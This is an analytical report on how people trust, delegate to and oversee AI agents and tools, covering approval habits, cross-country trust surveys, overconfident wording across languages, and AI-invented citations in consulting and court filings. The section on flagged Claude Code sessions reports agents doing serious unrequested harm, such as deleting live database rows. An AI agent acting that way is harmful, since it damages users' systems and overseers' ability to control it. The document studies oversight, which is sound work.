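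Even if workers do delegate 27 per cent of their work, 62 per cent of them can still call agents unreliable, because the first figure is a share of work and the second is a share of people. People who distrust agents might give them only meeting notes and other tasks where a mistake does little harm. Or the 38 per cent who didn't call agents unreliable might do nearly all the delegating. They could account for the whole average by handing over 71 per cent of their own work.

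### How distrust and approval can go together

A person can reasonably distrust an agent's finished work while approving almost every step that produced it. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to write the London analyst's memo, and each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that the whole memo is free of errors is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. Since about one memo in three would contain a mistake, the analyst would be right to call the agent unreliable, even though she could reasonably expect any single step to be fine.

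A survey question about agents in general measures something different from a question about one command. Trust can be limited to particular functions of an agent, a property Lee and See call specificity. An analyst may trust an agent to open a file but not to interpret a lease, yet if the only question is whether agents are reliable, she has to give one answer for both.

The surveys and records also cover different people. Asana's respondents did many kinds of office work, and the survey was not limited to people who use agents. Claude Code's users mostly do software engineering, and Anthropic reports in a later analysis that they average 20 hours a week with the tool. People who distrust it too much to use it don't appear in its records. The agents had also improved by 2026, so some people who called them unreliable in August 2025 may since have changed their minds. Nationality may matter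 too, because people in different countries answer questions about trust differently.

Software engineers can also check an agent's work more easily. They can run the code, compare it with the previous version and undo a change. Anthropic notes that in fields such as law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort or as much expertise as producing it. A lawyer with the same attitude to agents as a programmer might therefore delegate less, or check less of what she delegates.

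Checking takes time even when it is easy. If a job produces 100 permission requests and reading each one properly takes half a minute, the user spends 50 minutes reading them. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. People who don't trust an agent may still approve its requests because checking them properly would use up most of the time it saves.

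Pressure to deliver adds to this. An employee who misses a deadline may get the blame the same day, whereas a defect may not appear for months. In that situation, the employee approves everything for lack of time, and a survey about trust would not predict this behavior.

### What the records leave out

A log can show that the analyst accepted the agent's memo after four minutes and changed two sentences, but not that the growth figure was five years old or whether four minutes was long enough to review the memo. She may have spent that time checking the one figure that mattered, or correcting the grammar.

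Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

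These figures show that manual approval sometimes failed to prevent serious harm. They are weaker evidence that auto mode is safer. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other. People also chose which mode to use, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The analysis counted harmful actions rather than wrong results, so a program that passed its tests but calculated every refund incorrectly would not count as harm unless somebody noticed.

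### Whether oversight is eroding or changing form

Users who approve more actions automatically as they gain experience may be losing the ability to oversee agents, or they may be getting better at deciding when to look. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight "degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task get less practice at finding evidence and weighing alternatives, so their skills fade, and they know less about the state of the work. As judging becomes harder, they turn to shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. They are then least prepared to intervene on the rare occasions when intervention matters most.

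Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next model's work harder to scrutinise. They present this loop as a possibility rather than something observed in a deployed agent.

They base their case for declining skills on studies of other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of boredom and inattention, and a study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this directly measures whether someone who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer errors than before. Lee and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their results can't show a decline either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a small study, experience with agents made no detectable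 difference to how many silent defects programmers fixed, which supports neither side.

The other reading, which Anthropic gives, is that experienced users move from approving each step to stepping in when needed. The rise in interruptions fits this reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* also supports it, finding that 69.2 per cent of respondents interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. But 40.2 per cent of respondents also said they let an agent run with little active monitoring, and being ready to step in helps only if they are paying enough attention to know when.

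These rates are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's records of its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as good signs. Both interpretations could be right, since the groups and measures differ. But if either more or less intervention can indicate healthy oversight, counting interventions won't settle the dispute.

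The study of failed delegation can also support either side. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a type of failure rated it at least 0.6 points less severe on a five-point scale than people who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the failure was manageable, or they may have become complacent about it. People who had a very bad experience might also have stopped using agents, so a study of frequent users would have missed them. People who had experienced a failure also found it easier to notice, but this is partly because nobody can report a failure they missed.

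Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while keeping track of a longer plan. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second reply is more persuasive, because a user who has spent months learning where one model tends to fail may find that the next model fails elsewhere.

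Neither side wants people to approve every action. Anthropic warns that rules requiring this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, though it also has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells agents that work for long periods. Mitchell and colleagues would reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement and let people review related changes together. The two sides disagree about whether users will still be able to judge the work when they review it, which researchers could test.

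| What to measure | If the ability to oversee is eroding | If experienced users step in when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that the same people catch over several months | Fewer over time | As many or more, especially serious ones |
| Timing of interruptions | Little related to whether the agent is going wrong | Mostly when the agent is going wrong |
| Time spent checking as tasks become riskier | Changes little | Increases |
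| Quality of people's own work without the agent | Declines | Need not change |

Planted errors would be the most useful evidence, because researchers would know what a competent reviewer should have caught. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for this reason. They also suggest tracking how quickly reviewers work and how often they overrule the agent, but these measures are ambiguous unless researchers know how often the agent was wrong. If an agent's error rate falls from 10 in 100 to 4 in 100, and a reviewer catches half the errors both times, her corrections will fall from 5 to 2 though she is just as vigilant. A faster review may mean that she has stopped reading or that she has learned where to look.

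The researchers would have to follow the same people, including those who stop using the agent, and keep the planted errors equally difficult throughout. Several months might not be enough, because professional skills may fade over years. Anthropic's February analysis could not have detected a decline that slow, because even its earliest users had joined only about five months before. To show that using agents caused a decline, researchers would also need a comparison group, perhaps people randomly assigned to do part of their work without an agent.

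Employers could collect some of this evidence themselves, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting it would be a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use it to judge performance. Employees who expected that could start hunting for planted errors instead of checking the work as a whole. Approval rates for Claude Code are becoming less informative. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting, so there are fewer human approvals to count.

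## How reliance differs between countries and languages

Reliance on AI can go wrong in different ways in different countries because people differ in how readily they accept a system's output, and because a system may be more accurate, or sound more confident, in one language than in another. Most international research has only surveyed people, without considering how well the system performs.

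Suppose staff in three offices each receive 1,000 answers from an AI adviser. The staff in each office accept a fixed share of the answers and can't tell right ones from wrong ones.

| Office | Right answers | Share accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, trusting staff | 950 | 90% | 45 | 95 |
| Accurate system, sceptical staff | 950 | 60% | 30 | 380 |
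| Less accurate system, trusting staff | 850 | 90% | 135 | 85 |

The two trusting offices would score the same on a survey of trust, but staff in one accept three times as many wrong answers as staff in the other. The sceptical staff accept the fewest wrong answers but make the most mistakes overall, because they reject so many right ones.

### Managers in seven countries

Cultural tightness is how strictly a society enforces its norms. People in a tight culture know what others expect of them and face disapproval for departing from it, while a loose culture tolerates more variety. In *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making*, Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell (2026) studied whether tightness affects how much managers rely on AI when making strategic decisions. They gave 172 managers in seven countries a vignette (a short written scenario) and asked what they would do.

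Copenhagen Business School's *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?* found that managers in tighter cultures relied more on an AI's advice, and that government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further. It attributes this to clearly defined rules, hierarchies and norms. A manager in a tight culture may see endorsement as a sign of what the authorities expect. But she may also take it as evidence that the technology works, or think that nobody will blame her for following officially approved advice.

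A vignette measures only what people say they would do, and a manager who would follow an AI's advice about an imaginary acquisition might hesitate if her own board had to approve a real one. The study also did not test whether the advice was right, so it can't show which managers relied on it appropriately.

Seven countries are also a very small sample for a claim about culture, and recruiting more managers in each country (the average is about 25) would not enlarge it. Across seven countries, two unrelated national characteristics will have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about one time in four. The apparent effect of tightness could therefore come from something else that happens to correlate with it, such as how long companies in each country have used AI.

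Researchers also disagree about whether tightness is a useful measure. *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* (2025) argues that a society can be tight in one domain and loose in another. For example, a country with strict norms about family life may not have strict norms about taking advice at work. The paper also argues that individualism and collectivism account for much of what the concept describes.

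### Trust and fear around the world

The largest recent survey of trust in AI covered 48,340 people in 47 countries and ran online between November 2024 and January 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. National figures ranged from 79 per cent in Nigeria to 25 per cent in Finland. Among employees asked about AI at work, 63 per cent in emerging economies and 45 per cent in advanced ones were willing to trust it. A University of Melbourne team conducted the survey independently, with some of the funding coming from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG.

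The survey defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system, either by relying on its output or by giving it information. This is closer to an intention, whereas most researchers use the word to mean an expectation that the system will perform well. The definition also combines two risks that people may treat differently. For example, someone might happily use an AI's market summary but refuse to upload a client's accounts.

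In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people in each of 20 countries how afraid they were of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Average fear exceeded 64 out of 100 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and was below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. In all 20 countries, AI judges were the most or second most feared of the six roles.

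Among the six countries at the extremes of the fear survey, less trust does not consistently go with more fear, so fear is not simply the opposite of trust.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Average fear of AI in six occupations |
|---|---|---|
| India | 76% | Among the three highest |
| China | 68% | Among the three lowest |
| Saudi Arabia | 62% | Among the three highest |
| Turkey | 56% | Among the three lowest |
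| United States | 41% | Among the three highest |
| Japan | 28% | Among the three lowest |

Differences in how people use rating scales could explain some of this. Respondents in India and Saudi Arabia may appear both trusting and afraid because they favour the high end of any scale, and those in Japan may appear neither because they avoid it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that other researchers can convert their published scores into ranks. But scale use can't explain why China combines high trust with low fear, or why the United States combines low trust with high fear.

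A simpler explanation is that the surveys asked about different things. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned people to questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources or AI in general. Someone can be willing to use a chatbot and still fear the use of AI judges.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether cultural looseness was related to fear of AI, and found no significant correlation for any of the six occupations. They found none for individualism, national income or the rule of law either. These results are in some tension with the study of managers but don't refute it. With 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a moderate one. A manager may also readily take advice from an AI while fearing that one will replace her.

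Willingness to rely on AI differs between countries even after researchers adjust for people's general outlook. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries, who said whether they would use an AI as a companion, a mental-health adviser, a doctor or a teacher for their child. Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness. After the researchers adjusted for this trust and for optimism, anxiety, loneliness and life satisfaction, national levels of willingness still differed by nearly 30 percentage points. The remaining gap evidently reflects something about the countries themselves, but the survey does not show which characteristics are responsible.

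Deep-rooted culture can't explain all of the differences between countries, because attitudes have changed too quickly. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again two years later. Over that time, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 per cent across those countries, and from 43 to 21 per cent in Japan. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people learned more about the technology's limits as they used it. The two surveys questioned different people, so they can show national trends but not whether individuals changed their minds.

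### Does more trust mean less checking?

Professionals in the more trusting countries may check AI output less. The Melbourne survey offers some support for this. Among employees whose organisations use AI, those who trusted AI more at work reported doing less to engage with it critically, such as verifying its output or considering its limitations (standardised coefficient −0.24).

But AI literacy had a larger effect in the opposite direction (0.41). It is also higher in emerging economies, where 50 per cent of people report some AI training or education, compared with 32 per cent in advanced economies. A typical employee in an emerging economy may therefore have one characteristic associated with less checking and another associated with more.

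Employees with AI training were more likely than others to say that they regularly engaged critically with AI (53 per cent against 40), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63 per cent against 46). The second difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often employees used AI. Perhaps trained employees use AI for more kinds of work, or recognise and admit their lapses more readily.

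The survey's most quoted figure on this subject is that 66 per cent of employees who use AI have relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24 per cent who said they did so rarely. The figure does not measure over-reliance, because nobody established whether the output was right.

### When trust differs but reliance does not

In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) asked people about trust and also observed how they used advice. They recruited 351 people from OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and 302 from India. Participants played a simulated military or search-and-rescue mission, making four decisions with advice from a human expert and four with advice from an AI. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose among three options.

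Participants in India trusted the human adviser's abilities more, while those from OECD countries trusted the AI's more. Yet Agrawal reports that neither group showed much preference for following one kind of adviser over the other, so the trust scores would have been a poor predictor of behaviour.

The result is compatible with the Melbourne survey, in which India was the second most trusting country. The survey measured trust in AI alone, while the experiment compared AI with a human expert, and a person can trust AI a great deal but trust a human expert more.

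The experiment could not measure over-reliance, because the decisions had no single right answer. Each decision set the average number of people saved against the chance of saving anyone. For example, a 40 per cent chance of saving ten people saves four on average, while an 80 per cent chance of saving four people saves only 3.2 but is twice as likely to save somebody, so advice to choose either option is defensible. The researchers recruited the two groups through different online platforms, Prolific and Mechanical Turk, so some of the differences between them may reflect who uses each platform.

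A larger study, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), found a similar gap between trust and behaviour. Its 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice. Moral questions also lack an agreed right answer, so this is evidence that distrust does not prevent influence, but not that the influence was harmful.

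### One model, five languages

The other possible cause of national differences is the AI system itself. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three language models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They instructed the models to include a phrase expressing confidence in their answers. Speakers of each language classified the phrases as weak (such as "I think"), moderate, or strong (such as "I am 100% sure it is").

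They then calculated how often strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, the error rate was about 11 per cent in English, 15 per cent in German and Japanese, 16 per cent in French and 18 per cent in Mandarin. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, it was 38 per cent in English and 77 per cent in German. A German speaker who learned how far to trust Llama's confident answers by using it in English would trust them far too much in German.

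GPT-4o was also less accurate overall in the other languages, answering 76 to 78 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 81 per cent in English. Translation may account for part of the gap. The researchers used machine translation to put the English questions into French, German and Mandarin, which may have made some unclear or changed their meaning. All three models date from 2024, and a newer model could have smaller or different gaps.

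Using the same questions in every language isolates the effect of language, but it doesn't show how much a model knows about each country, which also matters to professionals. When the London analyst asks in English about a Polish lease, the model's English score is a poor guide to how well it knows Polish property law. Asking in Polish might help if the relevant sources are in Polish, or hurt if the model handles Polish less well. To find out, she would have to test both languages on leases whose correct reading a Polish lawyer has confirmed.

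Rathi and colleagues tested whether the confidence of an AI's wording affects how much readers rely on it. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them difficult geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Participants saw the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They never saw the AI's answer, so they had to decide from the wording alone.

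| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong (GPT-4o) | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded answers people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| The two multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The bottom row is the researchers' estimate of how often a person would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. This estimate is more than one and a half times as high in Japanese as in English. Because each participant read both languages, a difference between a participant's two languages can't simply reflect some people being more trusting than others.

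The estimate does not account for how often the model uses strong wording. In English, 42 per cent of GPT-4o's phrases were strong, compared with 53 per cent in German and at most 41 per cent in Japanese, where 59 per cent were weak. At these rates, out of 1,000 answers in each language, people would rely on about 31 strongly worded wrong answers in English, 51 in German and no more than 48 in Japanese. By this count, German looks at least as risky as Japanese, but the count omits wrong answers with weaker wording, which people also relied on more in Japanese than in English.

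Both calculations combine the model's errors on one set of questions with people's reactions to another. They assume that people react to confident wording the same way whatever the subject, which is doubtful for professionals reading about their own field.

The Japanese result also suggests that surveys of trust may not predict reliance. Japan had the second lowest trust in AI of the 47 countries in the Melbourne survey. Someone who knew only that would probably have predicted low reliance, but in this experiment reliance on confident answers was highest in Japanese. The participants were bilingual people answering obscure trivia, however, so they hardly represent Japan.

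### Why a hedge may fail to warn

In Japanese, writers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", even when they have little doubt. A reader who is used to this has good reason to pay less attention to such phrases.

The AI adviser described earlier hedged on 12 of its 20 wrong answers about leases and 16 of its 80 right ones. Its hedged answers were wrong 43 per cent of the time (12 of 28) and its unhedged answers 11 per cent (8 of 72), so a hedge was a strong reason to check the lease. If the adviser were just as accurate in another language but hedged on 59 of the 100 answers, 13 of them wrong and 46 right, its hedged answers would be wrong 22 per cent of the time and its unhedged answers 17 per cent. A hedge would then be almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

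Rathi and colleagues treat the discounting of hedges as a risk, because a model that hedges more in Japanese could seem safer in that language than it is. But discounting hedges harms a reader only if the hedges carry information about the model's accuracy. The hedges of the two Llama models carried very little, since the models were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak, moderate or strong.

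Readers can misjudge an AI's answer when its conventions for hedging differ from their own. They may reject a sound answer because they mistake a polite hedge for real doubt, or accept a bad one because they take a real warning as politeness. Literal translation can cause either mistake, which is a particular risk for companies whose staff pass AI-written summaries between languages.

Stating confidence as a percentage would avoid some of these misunderstandings, but only if the percentages matched how often the model was right in each language. Models seldom express their confidence unless asked, and Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on answers with no expression of confidence even more than on strongly worded ones.

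### From national averages to individual people

National averages are poor guides to individuals. Dong and colleagues asked people to rate which of eight traits, such as fairness or warmth, each occupation requires and how far AI could display them. They then counted how many of an occupation's requirements each person thought AI could meet. This count explained about 40 per cent of the variation in fear of AI across the averages for each country and occupation, but only 0.4 per cent across individuals. Averaging across 500 people cancels out most of their individual differences, so a pattern that is clear between countries can be nearly invisible among the people in an office.

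The published variances imply that individual ratings of fear typically differed from the average by about 30 points, while country averages typically differed from their mean by only 4 to 6 points. If one country averages 64 and another 53, a random person from the first will be more afraid than a random person from the second only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two countries had the same distribution of fear.

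Averages for groups of countries can mislead in the same way. Poles and Britons were about equally willing to trust AI (41 and 42 per cent), although Gillespie and colleagues count Poland as an emerging economy and Britain as an advanced one, and people in emerging economies were much more trusting on average.

Professionals may differ even more from their national average. They have more education than most people, know more about the subject, and work under rules that may be stricter than their country's customs. Apart from the study of 172 managers, few studies compare professionals across countries directly. *The Human Factor in AI Integration* (Francis Xavier, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes a study of professionals in Britain and Mexico. The study measured whether using AI changed their sense of autonomy and their confidence in their own creativity, and found that creative confidence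 rose among those with a more collectivist outlook. A separate experiment in the thesis found that willingness to take AI advice depended on a combination of individual traits, including mindfulness and creative confidence.

None of these studies gave professionals in several countries the same mix of right and wrong advice and measured how much of each they accepted. Such an experiment would need advice of equal quality in every language, confirmed by local experts, and enough people in each country to distinguish national differences from individual ones. It would also need to include people working in a second language, as many professionals in international firms do.

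## What miscalibrated reliance does to cross-border decisions

A cross-border knowledge decision is one made in one country using information or expertise from another. Managers in London deciding whether to buy a Polish distributor depend on people in Warsaw who know its leases, its customers and the local courts. If AI searches, translates or summarises what those people know, the managers may be unable to see what is missing. Staff who distrust the AI may redo its work without telling anyone.

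### How knowledge moves and where AI enters

Knowledge in a multinational company moves both ways between headquarters and subsidiaries, and from one subsidiary to another. For instance, headquarters might send out a design and learn from a subsidiary that local rules forbid one of the parts. *Knowledge Transfer in Cross-border Collaboration within Multinational Companies* (Hussain, 2025), a master's thesis that reviews 72 articles, lists cultural differences, lack of trust and rigid hierarchies among the obstacles to this transfer. Tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words, is especially difficult to pass on.

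In Norkin and Kirchner's *Interpersonal Trust Development in GenAI-augmented Organisations*, nine managers in Norway, Denmark, Germany, Britain and the United States said their staff used generative AI to summarise meetings, translate documents, draft reports and combine internal documents in different languages and from different regions. People can over-rely or under-rely on AI in each of these tasks, as the following invented examples illustrate.

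| Use of AI | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Accepting an answer that applies another country's rules | Asking a colleague to look up what the tool has already found |
| Translation | Accepting a mistranslated legal term | Paying for a second translation of an accurate text |
| Meeting summary | Acting on a summary that omits a condition | Listening to the whole recording when the summary is complete |
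| First draft | Sending out a draft with a wrong local figure | Rewriting a sound draft from scratch |

All nine managers said that generative AI had made them less certain about the quality of work. One said that people used to struggle to write about something they didn't understand, but "now, you can formulate something without understanding it". A colleague abroad, who may have only the document to go on, can therefore infer less about the writer's understanding from how well it reads. All the managers' companies had AI policies, but several said these dealt mostly with legal compliance and information security. One complained that the guidelines did not cover "what can go wrong".

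### Six interviews at a manufacturer

In *Working with AI*, Li and Baruah studied a century-old manufacturer they call GlobalMFG, which has subsidiaries in many countries. Between January and June 2026 they interviewed five engineers and a procurement specialist, all with at least eight years in their current role.

These employees mostly used AI before and after conversations with colleagues. An engineer who had moved from motors to sensors asked AI to explain the basic principles so he could ask specialists more focused questions. Another engineer used a tool after meetings that recorded what people had agreed to do and who would do it. Some also read AI-generated live captions during meetings when they could not follow a colleague's accent. The employees still preferred to ask experienced colleagues for specialist or local knowledge. One said that AI is useful only to someone who already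 has "half a bottle of knowledge".

Company documents described a strong commitment to AI, but access to it was uneven. One engineer knew about the AI meeting functions but lacked permission to use some of them. Another said the company had not yet issued an AI policy. Nobody described using AI to search the whole company's knowledge, though one engineer thought this might be useful in future.

Six interviews can show that these habits exist and how the people who have them explain them, but not how common the habits are, even within GlobalMFG. Li and Baruah transcribed the interviews in Chinese, so the participants may all come from one part of the company. The study doesn't report what their colleagues abroad thought of the resulting questions and summaries. Newer employees may be less likely to know whom to ask. Nobody tested whether the AI's answers were right, so the preference for asking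 colleagues could be sensible caution or under-reliance.

### When a summary drops a condition

This example is invented, including the legal condition. A lawyer in Warsaw tells the London firm on a call that the landlord will let the distributor keep its warehouse after the sale, provided the buyer registers the agreement with a local court within 30 days. An AI tool summarizes the hour-long call in ten bullet points, one of which is that the landlord has agreed to continue the lease.

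The London analyst, who was not on the call, copies this into her memo. Her manager compares the memo with the summary and finds they match. A Polish property lawyer might immediately ask about registration, but nothing in either document would prompt someone in London to do so, which makes the omission a silent defect. The firm buys the distributor, nobody registers the agreement, and after 30 days the landlord is free to end the lease.

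The error can also affect later deals. Suppose the firm stores the summary where its search tool can find it. A year later, a colleague working on another Polish purchase asks the tool whether a lease can continue after a sale. She gets a clear answer with a source, so she doesn't call the lawyer. The lawyer would have mentioned registration straight away, but without the call never learns that anyone misunderstood.

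The GlobalMFG interviews suggest that this last step is not inevitable, since the employees still consulted colleagues about local matters. But the engineer who was learning about sensors said that AI saved him from asking very basic questions. A basic question sometimes leads an expert to mention a condition the other person has never heard of.

A manager in Norkin and Kirchner's study pointed out that a transcript doesn't explain what problem a meeting was meant to solve. A tool working only from the transcript may therefore treat a vital condition as a minor detail. Sending the summary to the Warsaw lawyer before filing it would be an easy but imperfect safeguard, because she can compare it with what she remembers saying.

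### When a subsidiary redoes sound work

In another invented example, headquarters in London sends its Warsaw subsidiary an AI-generated forecast that the warehouse will need to hold 10,400 pallets a month next year. The forecast is sound, but the Warsaw team remembers that an earlier version of the tool overlooked a Polish public holiday, and they dislike receiving numbers from London without discussion. Two analysts spend four days building their own forecast, arrive at 10,300 pallets, and send London that figure without mentioning how it compares with the AI forecast.

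The company spent eight working days on a difference too small to change its decision. Managers in London see only a good forecast from a diligent team. The close match was evidence that the tool works in Poland, but nobody recorded it, so the team will probably repeat the work next year.

Redoing an AI's work is under-reliance only when the work was good enough to use. One manager told Norkin and Kirchner about having to discard and rewrite everything a team member had produced with AI. The manager thought the work was poor, and if it was, rejecting it was right. *From Challenges to Success*, a master's thesis based on 18 interviews in eleven multinationals, describes "cultural caution" as a hidden barrier to adopting AI. Whether such caution is a barrier or a safeguard depends on how good the AI's output is. The Warsaw team could find out by keeping both forecasts and comparing them with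 actual demand at the end of the year.

### Why one review rule does not suit every office

A check on AI output is worth making only if it prevents, on average, a loss greater than its cost. A company that worries about errors might still tell every office to check all AI output before using it. Suppose an uncaught error costs €2,000, and a check costs €150 and catches 80 per cent of errors. The AI's output is right 95 per cent of the time in one office and 80 per cent in another, perhaps because the tool handles the local language or law less well there.

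| | Output 95% right | Output 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss that a check prevents | 0.8 × 0.05 × €2,000 = €80 | 0.8 × 0.20 × €2,000 = €320 |
| Cost of the check | €150 | €150 |
| Net result of each check | €70 lost | €170 gained |

If each office handles 1,000 outputs, checking all of them leaves the company €100,000 better off than checking none. Checking only the less accurate office's outputs leaves it €170,000 better off. A company that looked only at its average accuracy of 87.5 per cent would miss this, because at that accuracy a check prevents a loss of €200 on average and seems worthwhile in every office.

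The value of a check also depends on who does it. If most errors in the less accurate office involve missing local conditions, reviewers at headquarters might catch only 30 per cent of them. Each check would then prevent an average loss of €120, which is less than it costs, even though one output in five is wrong. A local expert who charges €250 but catches 80 per cent would still be worth paying. A rule that sends everything to headquarters for review could therefore waste money in the office that most needs checking.

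A uniform rule is easy to explain and audit, and it doesn't require the company to know how accurate its tools are in each office, which takes work to find out. In this example, checking is worthwhile once more than 9.4 per cent of outputs are wrong. If a thorough audit of 100 outputs from the more accurate office found five errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 per cent, so even that audit would not quite establish whether checking is worthwhile there.

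The company could instead apply the same condition everywhere and let each office use its own figures, including one for how serious an error on the task would be.

### A consulting report with invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte's Australian firm to review the system behind its compliance rules for people on welfare. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books that do not exist and, according to Fortune (2025), included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the problems and alerted journalists, one of whom contacted the department in August.

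The department (DEWR) later released its correspondence with Deloitte. The firm had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and confirmed this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without saying that AI was the cause, and had broken its own policy on informing clients about AI.

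Nobody at Deloitte checked the formatted citations properly, perhaps because formatting citations sounds like a clerical task. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The department evidently missed the errors too, since it published the report.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, so the department still paid more than three-quarters of the price. Its staff also had to deal with the errors, and an academic whom neither party had hired did much of the checking. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but invented sources give readers good reason to doubt how carefully anyone checked the rest.

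### Invented cases in court

Lawyers in several countries have also filed documents containing cases that do not exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had made up. Israel's High Court has rebuked a lawyer for relying on AI hallucinations, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). Spain's Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer over 19 invented decisions, though it considered AI only one possible cause, according to Charlotin's database.

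Lawyers in some cross-border disputes have relied on case law that does not exist. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, describes a $21 million London case between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented. New Law Journal reports that in an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank and another party, a solicitor relied on his own client's legal research, which included 18 fake cases.

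Both the people responsible for invented citations and others involved in the case can lose money. In another English case, the court ordered a barrister and a law centre to pay £2,000 each plus tax, and the law centre lost £5,000 in fees, according to Hill Dickinson's *The use of AI and Professional Responsibilities*. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a New York judge's warning that such errors also waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. A lawyer who cites invented rulings may still be right about the law, so these errors don't always decide the case.

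### What published failures leave out

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases involving AI-invented material by November 2026. The cases come from dozens of countries, but his database covers the United States especially well because US court records are easier to obtain. It therefore can't show which country's lawyers are most careless.

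Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 64 of 100 British cases as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Only 18 involve lawyers or law-firm teams acting for others, and the rest are mixed or unclear. In some of the 100 cases, AI use is only suspected.

The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. Lee still regards the problem as significant. They could both be right, since neither knows what share of AI-assisted filings contain such errors. A fall in invented cases also doesn't mean other errors are falling. Hicks warns of AI-generated arguments that hurt the client, which are much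 harder to detect than an invented case.

Readers can also learn almost nothing about under-reliance from published failures. When a lawyer cites a case that an AI invented, the citation appears in a public document, the opponent has a reason to check it, and a judge may write a decision about it. If a lawyer instead discards a real, helpful case because an AI suggested it, the court receives a weaker argument and nobody outside the firm learns why. No newspaper would report that a consulting firm had spent a week redoing a correct analysis. A company that based its policy on published scandals would keep adding checks, even where the checks cost more than the errors.

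### Who answers for the error

Suppose a London firm uses an American company's AI tool to write a memo for a client in Lagos, and a lawyer at a separate firm in Warsaw reviews it. If the memo is wrong, several parties contributed, and different rules may apply to each.

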